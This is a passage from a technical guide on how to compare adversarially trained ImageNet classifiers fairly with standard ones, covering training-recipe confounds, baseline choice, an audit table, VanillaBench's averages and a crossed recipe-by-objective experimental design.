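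Weight decay matters mainly when it is too strong. When Singh and colleagues raised it tenfold from their default, from 0.05 to 0.5, robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 27.5% for ConvNeXt-T and from 44.0% to 37.2% for ViT-S, both with the convolutional stem. Lowering it tenfold changed the results by 0.3 points or less. They write that varying weight decay around the default had no impact on robustness, but their results at 0.5 contradict this.

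Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct label slightly less than full confidence by spreading part of the target over all the categories. Singh and colleagues tried spreading 0%, 10% and 20%, and found almost no effect on robust accuracy, which varied by no more than 0.2 points. They also report that keeping a moving average of the weights from recent training steps had little to no effect on robustness. They give no clean accuracies for either test, so the effect on the accuracy gap is unknown.

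Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, could also distort a comparison. During training, the network rescales its internal signals using the mean and variance of the current batch, and it stores running averages of both for use at test time. In adversarial training, those averages may come from attacked images alone or from a mix of attacked and ordinary ones, depending on the code. Two robust ResNet-50s can therefore share every listed setting and still process an ordinary photograph differently. Singh and colleagues' ablation cannot measure the size of this effect because it used ConvNeXt and ViT, whose layer normalisation computes statistics for each image separately. A careful record includes which images supplied the averages and whether the network was in training or test mode during the attack.

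The attack used in training is part of adversarial training itself, so it has no counterpart in the standard model, but it matters when comparing two robust checkpoints. Training with one attack step instead of two gave ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem higher clean accuracy (71.0% against 69.1%) and lower robust accuracy (46.4% against 47.5%). Replacing the adaptive version of PGD that Singh and colleagues normally used with plain PGD raised the ordinary ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered its robust accuracy by 1.1 points. A weaker search for adversarial examples thus trades some robustness for clean accuracy, while a better starting point or longer training can improve both.

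### First layers and activation functions

Small changes to a network are easy to overlook because its name often stays the same. The convolutional stem adds only 0.1% to ConvNeXt-T's number of weights. Under the basic recipe, it raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by half a point, but it raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 28.9% to 40.2% and under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total size of the changes, from 8.8% to 18.6%. For ViT-S, the stem raised the final model's clean accuracy by 3.3 points and its robust accuracy by 4.1 points. An adversarially trained model with this stem should therefore be compared with a standard model that also has it.

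*Robust Principles* (2023) reports an even larger effect from redesigning networks for robustness. When every network was trained with the same fast adversarial method, the redesigned ones had 4 to 9 points higher robust accuracy than existing convolutional networks and transformers. The redesigned ResNet-50 was more robust than a Wide ResNet-101-2 with 4.85 times as many weights. If a researcher compared such a model with an unmodified standard ResNet-50, the difference would include the effect of the redesign as well as the effect of adversarial training.

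Even a difference in activation function, the simple formula a network applies to its internal values between layers, was enough to overturn a published conclusion about which architecture is more robust. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth curve of roughly the same shape.

### A conclusion that changed with the training

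Two earlier studies had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected that the studies were unfair because they compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights to a transformer with about 86 million, and the training data, number of epochs and augmentation also differed. They therefore compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million weights, and trained both for 100 epochs. For adversarial training, they used one attack step at ℓ∞ 4/255.

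DeiT-S at first failed to learn. With its usual strong augmentation, it reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. When Bai, Mei and colleagues increased the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, the figure rose to about 44%. The transformer then appeared to have a clear advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50, which disappeared once they replaced ReLU with GELU:

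| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The experiment refutes the claim that a transformer's attention is what makes it more robust to these attacks, but the comparison was not fully matched. The activation function is arguably part of the architecture, and the rest of the recipes still differed because AdamW made the ResNet's training collapse and strong augmentation made it unstable. DeiT-S could be trained with the ResNet's optimiser, schedule and light augmentation, but its accuracy fell to 59.9% on clean images and 31.9% under 100-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was then almost the same as the ReLU ResNet-50's, and its clean accuracy was nearly 7 points lower. The ranking of the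 two architectures therefore depends on which one's recipe is used for both.

A second experiment by Bai, Mei and colleagues is a cleaner example because they changed only the augmentation. They attacked ordinarily trained models by placing four textured patches over up to 10% of the image. The ResNet-50 labelled 19.7% of the images correctly and the transformer, DeiT-S, 47.7%, although their clean accuracies were almost equal. Only DeiT-S had been trained with strong augmentation. When they retrained the ResNet with CutMix, it overtook DeiT-S with 49.1%, and with both CutMix and RandAugment it reached 52.4%.

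Later tests by Singh and colleagues limit how far the main result extends. Bai, Mei and colleagues' ResNet-50 and transformer are about equally robust to the kind of change they trained against, but the transformer is much more robust to the other kinds tested. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, the ResNet's robust accuracy is 35.54% and the transformer's is 36.56% at ℓ∞ 4/255. Under the ℓ2 attack, the ResNet scores 18.16% and the transformer 41.40%, and under the ℓ1 attack they score 3.90% and 21.82%. Because the training recipes still differ, these figures alone can't show how much of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture.

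### Equal epochs, equal compute and equal tuning

For a model trained for E epochs with k attack steps, the cost per training image, including the pass for the weight update, is

$$\text{passes per image} = E \times (k + 1)$$

With 90 epochs and three attack steps, Salman and colleagues' robust models needed 90 × 4 = 360 passes, while their standard models needed 90. A standard model with the same compute budget could have trained for about 360 epochs. This fourfold difference is at the low end of what is common. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

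With equal epochs, both models train on each photograph the same number of times and, if the batch size is the same, receive the same number of weight updates. This is the natural control for measuring the effect of adding the attack to training and changing nothing else. The robust model still gets more compute, but the extra compute is used to generate adversarial examples.

Comparing at equal compute suits a developer with a fixed budget who can train only one of the two models. The developer could extend the standard model's training to 360 epochs, which would test whether it can make use of four times the training, or cut the robust model's to 22 or 23, which would probably leave it undertrained. The developer could also spend the extra compute on a larger standard network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) shows that this choice matters.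 Its scaling laws for CIFAR-10 indicate that the best earlier robust models had trained on too little data for their size, so a smaller network with more data would have made better use of the same compute.

Comparing pass counts can also mislead when they leave out earlier training. Singh and colleagues note that their ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% robust accuracy with 150 passes per image, while an earlier ConvNeXt-T by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal needed 220 passes to reach 44.4%. But the 150 passes exclude the standard training behind the starting weights. If that training took more than 70 epochs, the total exceeds 220 passes. For the version with a convolutional stem, the extra 100 epochs of standard training bring the total to 250 passes, not counting the training that timm's developers had already done.

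Passes on small images also take less compute. Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-B for 200 epochs on images of 112 by 112 pixels and then for 20 epochs at 224 by 224. Compared with full-size training, this took about a quarter of the compute and lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final 20 epochs, the model scored 68.5% clean and 39.3% under attack. Those epochs, about a tenth of the total, added 13.2 points of robust accuracy, which readers couldn't tell from the total number of epochs or passes.

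Two checkpoints can differ in how many recipes their developers tried and rejected before settling on the final one. Researchers have refined standard ResNet-50 recipes for years, whereas MadryLab tuned nothing for its robust models, which probably favours the standard model. A comparison can also favour the robust model, if a group searches carefully for a good adversarial recipe and compares the result with an old standard checkpoint. Tuning effort is hard to equalise because ten adversarial trial runs with three attack steps use as much compute as forty standard runs. The developer has to decide whether to give both models the same number of trials or the same compute.

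Equal tuning can also conflict with a shared recipe. When DeiT-S was trained with the ResNet's recipe, both networks used settings that developers had chosen to suit the ResNet. For the causal question, equal epochs with one shared recipe is the clearest choice, provided the researcher states the difference in compute. A second pair in which each model has its own tuned recipe would show whether the conclusion depends on sharing a recipe.

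### Extra data that the label does not mention

Some checkpoints described as ImageNet models were also trained on other data. One example is MixedNUTS, the two-network entry in the RobustBench table. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined a robust network with a standard one without training either further. They observed that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Their method amplifies that difference before mixing the two networks' outputs, so the robust network's answer prevails when it is confident, and the standard network's answer can prevail when the robust network is unsure.

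The robust half is Liu and colleagues' largest Swin, and the standard half is a large ConvNeXt V2. The published list of components swaps the column headings "robust" and "accurate", but the mathematical symbols beside them identify the two halves correctly. The model card by Bai, Zhou and colleagues shows that the extra data went into the standard half, because it links to that half as a file named "convnextv2_large_22k_224_ema", and 22k is another common label for ImageNet-21k. The only version of ImageNet in the card's tags is the usual 1,000-category one, so someone who relied on the tags would miss the extra pre-training. The paper discloses the use of ImageNet-21k and presents it as an advantage of the method.

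On the leaderboard, MixedNUTS scores 2.56 points higher in clean accuracy than the robust Swin alone. The extra points come from a network that was trained on far more data and without adversarial training.

The AdvXL models are a more extreme case because Wang and colleagues used the extra images in the adversarial training itself. They trained on datasets of increasing size, from ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, to DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The DataComp-1B images have no category labels, so the researchers trained the image network to match each image with its caption. To process the captions, they used a CLIP-type text encoder that others had already trained on image-text pairs, and they kept it fixed during training. Those pairs are a second source of outside data.

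Wang and colleagues' largest model, with about a billion weights, reached 71.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Their code page lists its clean accuracy as 83.9%, which is 7.8 points higher than PyTorch's original ResNet-50, but a fair comparison would need a standard model with the same architecture, web images, text encoder and sequence of image sizes. The record doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because Wang and colleagues increased both the amount of data and the model size, and the largest earlier models had only about 200 million weights.

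Results from other models also suggest caution in attributing such gains to data. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2%, whereas a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on much larger ones. The attacks, which included noise, masks and style changes, did not use the models' gradients, so these percentages don't apply to PGD or AutoAttack.

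Synthetic images are another form of extra training data. Wu and colleagues scaled up synthetic data and model size, and reached 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet. That is only half a point above AdvXL, which could be due to chance on a test set of 5,000 images. Synthetic images can also raise a score without a matching gain on new photographs. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the gains were largest on test images that closely resembled images in the synthetic training set. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the most similar 1%, could give about the same robustness as the full set. An audit should therefore establish how the developer made the images and whether anyone checked them for close matches with the test set.

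RobustBench adds notes to some entries, such as "It uses additional 1M synthetic images in training" in its CIFAR-100 table. These notes are a good place to start, but the MixedNUTS card shows why the weight files and the paper are also worth checking.

### How the developers chose the checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and developers usually release one. Singh and colleagues chose the most robust checkpoint using 4,000 ImageNet images that did not overlap with the 5,000 test images. They used a one-step attack for their small models and switched to ten steps for the larger ones because the one-step results were too close to separate the candidates.

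Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test images would inflate the result. Suppose a run produces ten equally good checkpoints, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%. On 5,000 images, chance typically moves each measured score by about 0.7 points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint would appear about 1.1 points better than it is. The bias is smaller in practice because checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, but it always favours the model whose developers had more candidates to choose from.

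The way developers choose which checkpoint to release can distort a comparison, even when they keep the test images separate. For example, they might release the robust checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy but the last standard checkpoint. The robust checkpoint may then come from well before the end of the run, so the published number of epochs can overstate how long it trained. A fair comparison uses the same rule for both models, either the last checkpoint or the one that scores best on a stated measure using a separate set of images.

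### An audit table

The table below is for one pair of models, and each empty cell should contain a documented setting or the word "unknown". If the starting weights, training data, architecture or number of epochs differ or are unknown, the accuracy gap is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The last column gives measured effects in percentage points where ablations exist. These effects come from particular networks and recipes, so they indicate which differences deserve attention but should not be used to correct a gap.

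| Training difference | Robust model | Standard model | Measured effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, with the epochs behind them | | | Trained instead of random start, robust models: clean +4.9 to +8.4, robust +4.5 to +9.9 |
| All training images, including those behind starting weights, text encoders and generated pictures | | | ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet start, robust models: robust −0.4 to +0.2 |
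| Augmentation | | | Heavy instead of light, robust models: clean −3.5 to +1.6, robust −0.4 to +5.3 |
| Number of epochs | | | 300 instead of 50, robust models: clean +0.7 to +4.5, robust +2.0 to +5.7 |
| Passes per image and image sizes in training | | | Mostly 112-pixel instead of 224-pixel training, robust ViT-B: clean −2.5, 20-step PGD −2.0 |
| Optimiser and schedule | | | Standard ResNet-50: smooth schedule, clean +0.5; AdamW instead of SGD, clean −1.0 |
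| Weight decay | | | Ten times the default, robust models: robust −6.8 and −20.0 |
| Label smoothing and weight averaging | | | Robust models: 0.2 or less from smoothing, little or none from averaging |
| Type of normalisation and the images behind any stored averages | | | No figure |
| First layers | | | Convolutional stem, fully trained robust ViT-S: clean +3.3, robust +4.1 |
| Activation function | | | GELU instead of ReLU, robust ResNet-50: clean +0.6, robust +9.1 |
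| Combination with another network, or changes after training | | | MixedNUTS instead of its robust half: clean +2.6 |
| Rule and images used to choose the checkpoint | | | No figure |
| Number of recipes tried | | | No figure |

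## Choosing the standard model to compare with

Public collections offer dozens of candidates for the standard model column of the audit table, from small networks designed for phones to recent record holders. The accuracy gap depends as much on which one is chosen as on the robust model.

The ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 has 63.86% clean accuracy. A researcher could compare it with any of these:

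| Standard model | Its clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet, a small network of similar accuracy | 64.25 | −0.39 |
| ResNet-50, same recipe with ε = 0 | 75.80 | −11.94 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch's older weights (V1) | 76.13 | −12.27 |
| ResNet-50, timm's A1 recipe | 80.10 | −16.24 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch's newer weights (V2) | 80.86 | −17.00 |
| Median published model | 82.60 | −18.74 |
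| Best model published by 2020 | 90.20 | −26.34 |
| Best model on record | 91.00 | −27.14 |

The A1 figure comes from *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, in which Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) tested fifty ResNet-50s with identical architecture and training images. Bunzel collected the median and the two records from a public leaderboard. Every subtraction in the table is correct, but only one gap comes close to measuring the effect of adversarial training on this network.

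### What each baseline can answer

Comparing with the ε = 0 model shows the effect of adversarial training itself, because Salman and colleagues trained that model the same way except for the attack. However, few groups publish an ε = 0 model.

The usual substitute is a standard model of the same architecture from a public collection. For this robust model, PyTorch's V1 weights are a good substitute because they make the gap only 0.33 points larger. Both groups trained for 90 epochs with the same momentum, weight decay and learning-rate schedule. The main documented difference is the batch size (256 for PyTorch, 512 for Salman and colleagues). The V1 weights would be a much worse match for a robust ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, whose better recipe would make the gap look too small.

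Published records show how far a robust model is behind the best that standard training has achieved. Using the record from the year the robust model came out is meant to allow for later progress, but it hardly changes the result in this example, because the best model of 2020 was already within 0.8 points of the overall record. Neither record is a close comparison for a ResNet-50. The median published model isn't a natural choice either, because it depends on which results people happened to submit.

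For a buyer, the relevant baseline is the best standard model that runs on the same hardware at an acceptable speed. A model card on Hugging Face compares networks of the ResNet family on one GPU. The most accurate of them reaches 86.72% and processes 451 images per second, while the A1 ResNet-50 processes 3,461. A buyer who needs the higher speed can't use the slower network, so its accuracy shouldn't count in the comparison.

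Researchers can't measure a loss of clean accuracy by comparing with a standard model chosen for its equal clean accuracy, such as the ShuffleNet, because that choice makes the gap close to zero. They can use such a model to test whether two models that do equally well on ordinary photographs differ in something else, such as their accuracy on shifted images. But a ShuffleNet also differs from a ResNet-50 in size and design, so a difference in their results may have nothing to do with adversarial training.

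### Better recipes for the same network

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and for years researchers used it as a baseline without training it very well. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, found published accuracies for the unmodified network ranging from 75.2% to 79.5%. They searched for better training recipes and released three, called A1, A2 and A3, with trained weights in timm. PyTorch's V2 weights come from a similar effort in the same year.

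| Recipe | Epochs | Image size in training (pixels) | Hours on four V100 GPUs | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch V1 | 90 | 224 | not stated | 76.1 |
| timm A3 | 100 | 160 | 15 | 78.1 |
| timm A2 | 300 | 224 | 55 | 79.8 |
| timm A1 | 600 | 224 | 110 | 80.4 |
| PyTorch V2 | 600 | 176 | not stated | 80.9 |

Better training improves other networks too. *Revisiting ResNets* reports that it alone raised one ResNet's ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, while two architecture changes added only another 1.2 points.

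The Hugging Face card lists 18 sets of weights for the plain ResNet-50, all tested on images of 224 by 224 pixels. PyTorch's V1 is the least accurate. The most accurate reaches 81.18%, and its file name indicates that it was first trained on about a billion Instagram images. Depending on which of these baselines is used, the gap for the same robust model ranges from −12.27 to −17.32 points, even though the architecture is the same.

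Researchers can easily use one of these baselines by accident, because loading the default ResNet-50 weights now gives V2, and PyTorch warns that the default may change in later versions. Naming V1 or V2 in the code avoids the problem, and so does stating in the paper which one was used.

Published figures for the same weights also differ. Gavrikov and colleagues measured 80.10% for A1 and 80.34% for PyTorch V2, while the developers report 80.4% and 80.86%. Image cropping probably explains the difference for A1. Wightman and colleagues kept 95% of each image's width and height, and their own result falls to 80.14% with the more common 87.5%. Testing A1 on 288-pixel instead of 224-pixel images raises its accuracy to 81.22%, according to the Hugging Face card. A researcher should therefore take both accuracies from a single test. In this example, doing so makes little difference for A1, because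 Gavrikov and colleagues' figures for the robust model and its ε = 0 counterpart are both within 0.01 points of those from Salman and colleagues. For PyTorch V2, using Gavrikov and colleagues' figure reduces the gap from 17.00 points to 16.48.

The developers' figures are also slightly higher than a typical run would give. PyTorch published the best of three runs. Wightman and colleagues trained A1 ten times with different random seeds, and the weights they released are 0.14 points more accurate than the average of those runs. These differences don't matter for a gap of 16 points, but they could matter when comparing two good recipes.

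The choice of baseline also affects comparisons of how important each layer is. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random values and measured how much the network's output changed. Adversarial training made the early layers more important, and the average effect of randomizing a layer grew with ε. Their detailed results show that the improved standard recipes also shifted importance towards the early layers, although their abstract describes the two trends as opposite. If the detailed results are right, comparing the robust ResNet-50 with an A1 model would understate how much adversarial training increases the importance of the early layers, because the A1 recipe increases it too.

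### Splitting the gap into training and recipe

The ε = 0 model makes it possible to divide the 16.24-point gap to A1 into two parts:

$$\underbrace{63.86-80.10}_{-16.24} \;=\; \underbrace{(63.86-75.80)}_{-11.94} \;+\; \underbrace{(75.80-80.10)}_{-4.30}$$

The robust model scores 11.94 points below a standard model trained with the same recipe, which in turn scores 4.30 points below one trained with the A1 recipe. More than a quarter of the gap between the robust model and the A1 model therefore comes from the recipe, not from adversarial training. The best model on record scores another 10.90 points above the A1 model. Those points come from a different architecture, a larger network, other training data and any other differences from a ResNet-50.

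The split assumes that adversarial training would cost 11.94 points under any recipe. To check that, a researcher would need the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 with the A1 recipe. If r is that accuracy, the loss from adversarial training under A1 is 80.10 − r, and the assumption holds only if

$$r = 80.10 - 11.94 = 68.16$$

If r were 72, adversarial training would lower accuracy by 8.10 points under A1 instead of 11.94, and the better recipe would add 8.14 points to the robust model's accuracy but only 4.30 to the standard model's. If r were 64, the robust model would gain almost nothing from A1, and adversarial training would lower accuracy by 16.10 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is also present.

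There is some reason to expect r to be above 68.16. In Singh and colleagues' ablation, better recipes raised the clean accuracy of robust models by 7.7 to 9.7 points, more than the 4.30 that A1 adds to the standard ResNet-50. But they used other architectures, and developers of standard models chose the details of A1 without adversarial training in mind. The safest way to describe the split is that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.94 points under the plain recipe, and that the A1 recipe adds 4.30 points to a standard model.

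### VanillaBench and its averages

Bunzel's VanillaBench applies several of these baselines to a whole leaderboard, RobustBench. It covers 186 models: 98 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, 20 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are datasets of very small images in 10 and 100 categories, respectively.

The published standard accuracies come from Papers with Code, a site that collects results from machine-learning papers. Its ImageNet board had 105 entries, ranging from 38.1% for a method that learns from only a few examples to 91.0%. Bunzel took the best entry, the median, and the median of the top ten, and calculated each of them again without the entries marked as using extra training data. For each robust model, Bunzel also looked up the best standard model published by the same year and a standard model of the same architecture. The results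 for ImageNet are:

| Reference | Its clean accuracy (%) | Mean gap (points) | Range of gaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 91.00 | −17.88 | −38.08 to −9.52 |
| Median of the ten best | 89.85 | −16.73 | −36.93 to −8.37 |
| Median model | 82.60 | −9.48 | −29.68 to −1.12 |
| Best model by the same year | 91.00 (median) | −17.76 | −37.28 to −9.52 |
| Same architecture | 83.12 (median) | −8.52 | −20.51 to +0.39 |

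On the CIFAR collections, the mean gap to a standard model matched by architecture was −7.59 points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, −3.50 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks and −17.47 for CIFAR-100. The loss that comes with robustness therefore varies a lot between datasets and threat models. However, more than half of the CIFAR matches use a related architecture because Bunzel found no figure for the exact one.

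Three of the ImageNet rows contain the same information about the robust models, because the best, median and top-ten references are constants. Each of those gaps is the model's clean accuracy minus a fixed number. The 30 models average 73.12%, which is 17.88 points below 91.00% and 9.48 points below 82.60%. A constant reference puts the loss of accuracy in context, but it ranks the models exactly as their clean accuracy does.

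Bunzel also finds that the gap has narrowed. In 2019, robust ImageNet models averaged 62.56% and the best standard model had 87.54%, a difference of 24.98 points. By 2024, robust models averaged 77.35% and the best standard model had 91.00%, a difference of 13.65 points. Better adversarial training probably explains some of this, but robust models have also grown. The 2019 average matches RobustBench's figure for a single model, MadryLab's ResNet-50, while the leading robust models since then are large transformers and ConvNeXts.

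The same-architecture row is the most useful for judging how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel used V1 weights for the architectures in PyTorch's collection, to keep to the originally published recipes. For the ResNet-50 in the worked example, V1 weights and RobustBench's clean accuracy of 64.02% give a gap of −12.11 points, which is close to the −11.94 of the real matched pair. But this agreement depends on Salman and colleagues having used nearly the same recipe as PyTorch V1. With V2 weights, the gap would be −16.84 points.

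Original training recipes also improved over time. ResNet-50 was originally trained for 90 epochs with light augmentation, while DeiT, a transformer from several years later, was trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and heavy augmentation. A baseline trained with the original recipe is therefore much stronger for a recent architecture than for an old one. The average of −8.52 includes both old and recent architectures, and only some of the robust models behind it had far better recipes than their standard counterparts.

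The architectures also sometimes differ. When a robust model had a modified architecture, such as one with an added convolutional stem, Bunzel compared it with the nearest standard design. VanillaBench still counts all 30 ImageNet matches as direct. Adding the stem raised the clean accuracy of Singh and colleagues' robust ViT-S by 3.3 points. If the stem would also improve a standard ViT-S, comparing the robust model with an unmodified ViT-S understates the loss from adversarial training.

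One of the 30 robust models may be the undefended ResNet-50 in RobustBench's table. Bunzel reports that an unnamed ImageNet model beats its architecture match by 0.39 points, and this ResNet-50 is exactly 0.39 points above PyTorch V1. The package's count of 30 ImageNet models also includes it. If it is Bunzel's unnamed model, leaving it out would change the mean same-architecture gap from −8.52 to about −8.83 and the mean gap to the best model from −17.88 to about −18.00. These corrections are small, but they would remove the only ImageNet case in which a robust model seemed to beat its standard counterpart.

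The attempt to exclude extra data did not work for the strongest models. Bunzel's best ImageNet accuracy, 91.00%, and top-ten median are the same with and without entries that used extra data. Bunzel attributes the 91.00% to CoCa, an image-text model that seems to have learned from data well beyond ImageNet, and warns that the site's label for extra data is imperfect. Since VanillaBench describes 29 of the 30 ImageNet models as trained without additional data, the gap of −17.88 probably reflects differences in data as well as in architecture and adversarial training.

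The tables are the best source for figures from VanillaBench, because some of Bunzel's descriptions of the results don't match them. In two chart captions, Bunzel gives the ImageNet reference as 93.58%, but the best accuracy in the tables is lower. In another, Bunzel puts robust ImageNet models 8.5 to 20 points below their matched counterparts, but 8.5 is the average gap and many models have a smaller one. Bunzel also calls the gap "universally negative" despite gaps of +0.39 on ImageNet and +0.40 on CIFAR-10.

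These problems don't overturn the main finding that robust models usually have clearly lower clean accuracy than standard ones, and that papers on robustness seldom show by how much. But they make VanillaBench a less reliable measure of how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel proposes testing all the models under one protocol in future work. This would remove differences in testing, but differences in training recipe would remain unless someone also trained new standard models.

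### Crossing the objective with the recipe

If nobody has published a suitable ε = 0 model, the researcher has to train one. If the developers have fully documented the robust model's recipe, the simplest approach is to repeat it without the attack. But a shared recipe can favour one of the two training objectives.

Wightman and colleagues showed how much this can matter in a comparison of two architectures, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. They put considerable effort into tuning a recipe for each, keeping the batch size and the 300 epochs the same, and then trained both networks with both recipes:

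| Clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-50's recipe (A2) | DeiT-S's recipe (T2) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

The ResNet wins by 0.3 points with the A2 recipe, while the transformer wins by 1.2 points with T2. Training both models with the same recipe therefore didn't make the comparison neutral, because the winner depended on which recipe was used.

The same design works for adversarial training if the two objectives take the place of the two architectures. The researcher tunes one recipe for standard training and another for adversarial training, and then uses each recipe with each objective:

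| | Recipe tuned for standard training | Recipe tuned for adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | a | b |
| Adversarial training | c | d |

The letters stand for clean accuracy, and the researcher also measures robust accuracy in every cell. The difference c − a is the effect of adversarial training under the standard model's recipe, and d − b is its effect under the robust model's recipe. The difference d − a compares the two models when each uses the recipe that suits it. If a is 80, b is 78, c is 65 and d is 70, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 15 points under the standard model's recipe, by 8 under the robust model's, and by 10 when each model uses its own.

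These three results have a fixed order if each recipe really gives the highest clean accuracy for its own objective. In that case a is at least b and d is at least c, so

$$c-a \;\le\; d-a \;\le\; d-b$$

A researcher who trains only with the standard model's recipe gets the largest estimate of how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses. Many robust checkpoints, including MadryLab's, come from recipes developed for standard models, so comparisons that use them probably overstate the loss from well-tuned adversarial training. The standard model's recipe may not give the largest estimate if the researcher tunes the adversarial recipe for robust accuracy, since the most robust recipe may not have the highest clean accuracy.

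The best recipes for standard and adversarial training differ for several reasons. Augmentation, weight decay and similar methods make training harder so that a network doesn't just memorise its images. Adversarial training also makes training harder, so adding the same amount of augmentation may be too much, at least early on. In an extreme case, Singh and colleagues tried to combine heavy augmentation with random starting weights, and the attempt failed. Overfitting also differs. Wightman and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 still improved between 300 and 600 epochs, whereas an adversarially trained network can lose robust accuracy if it trains for too long.

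### Equal tuning, several seeds and the cost

Tuning can change accuracy by more than some of the effects researchers want to measure. When Wightman and colleagues raised the learning rate of the A2 recipe from 0.002 to 0.005 and left everything else the same, clean accuracy went from 78.24% to 79.85%. If a researcher tuned the learning rate for standard training and reused it for adversarial training, the robust model could easily lose a point or more of accuracy.

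Equal tuning means searching the same range of settings, with the same number of trials, for both objectives. The researcher should select standard recipes by clean accuracy and adversarial ones by robust accuracy, with the norm, ε and training attack fixed in advance. Selecting adversarial recipes by clean accuracy alone would favour those that barely train the network to resist attacks. Recipes, like checkpoints, should be selected on images separate from the test images.

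The expense is considerable. A2 takes 55 hours on four V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU, or 220 GPU-hours for one standard ResNet-50. Adversarial training with three attack steps would take four times as much, about 880 GPU-hours. The table gives estimates on that basis, assuming that the time per epoch stays the same for shorter runs:

| Work for a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels | GPU-hours, 90 epochs | GPU-hours, 300 epochs |
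|---|---|---|
| One matched pair | 330 | 1,100 |
| Two-by-two design, one seed | 660 | 2,200 |
| Two-by-two design, three seeds | 1,980 | 6,600 |
| Ten full-length tuning trials for each objective | 3,300 | 11,000 |

Newer GPUs would need fewer hours, but the proportions should stay roughly the same. Tuning takes more GPU hours than the experiment it prepares for, and adversarial training accounts for four-fifths of the total.

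Short trials save compute, and PyTorch's developers used them to discard unpromising options, but they can also lead someone to reject a method that helps in longer training. Wightman and colleagues tested stochastic depth, which skips random parts of the network during training. It raised the accuracy of the 600-epoch A1 recipe from 79.94% to 80.38%, but lowered that of the 100-epoch A3 recipe from 78.06% to 77.57%.

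Extra seeds are needed mostly for small effects. Wightman and colleagues trained the A2 ResNet-50 with 100 seeds and obtained accuracies from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each objective has n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With σ = 0.10, the standard error of the gap is 0.14 points for one run of each model and 0.08 for three. Chance in training therefore can't plausibly explain a gap of 11.94 points, even with a single pair. The 0.12-point loss of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.01 is smaller than the standard error for one pair. The 0.10 comes from standard training, and adversarially trained models may vary more, so it is worth running at least three seeds of the robust model before relying on the formula.

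### Starting both models from one checkpoint

A researcher can use less compute by starting from a published standard model and making two copies. The researcher continues training one copy on ordinary images and the other on adversarial ones, with the same number of epochs and the same learning-rate schedule. With 50 further epochs and three attack steps, the pair would need about 180 GPU-hours on the same V100s, a little over half as many as training a 90-epoch pair from random weights.

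The first copy is essential because comparing the robust model with the starting checkpoint would count 50 epochs of extra training as part of the effect of adversarial training. Keeping the starting checkpoint as a third model is still useful because it shows whether the extra standard training helped or harmed. A carefully tuned checkpoint such as A1 may well get worse when training resumes at a high learning rate, which would make the gap between the robust model and the first copy look too small.

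This design measures the effect of making an existing standard model robust. That may differ from the effect of adversarial training from random weights, which gave Singh and colleagues much less accurate robust models. Developers of recent robust models often start from a standard checkpoint, and a shared start better matches how those models were trained. The starting weights of MadryLab's ResNet-50 are unknown, so a researcher can't tell which design is right for it.

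When training a new standard model isn't possible, the best option is to compare the robust model with the public standard model whose documented training recipe is closest to its own, even if a more accurate one is available. A second comparison, with the best standard model a user could run instead, measures how much accuracy the user would lose by choosing the robust model. For the ResNet-50 in the worked example, the gaps would be −12.27 points against PyTorch V1 and −17.00 against PyTorch V2, each published with the name and training recipe of the weights used.

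## Giving both models the same input and the same perturbation limit

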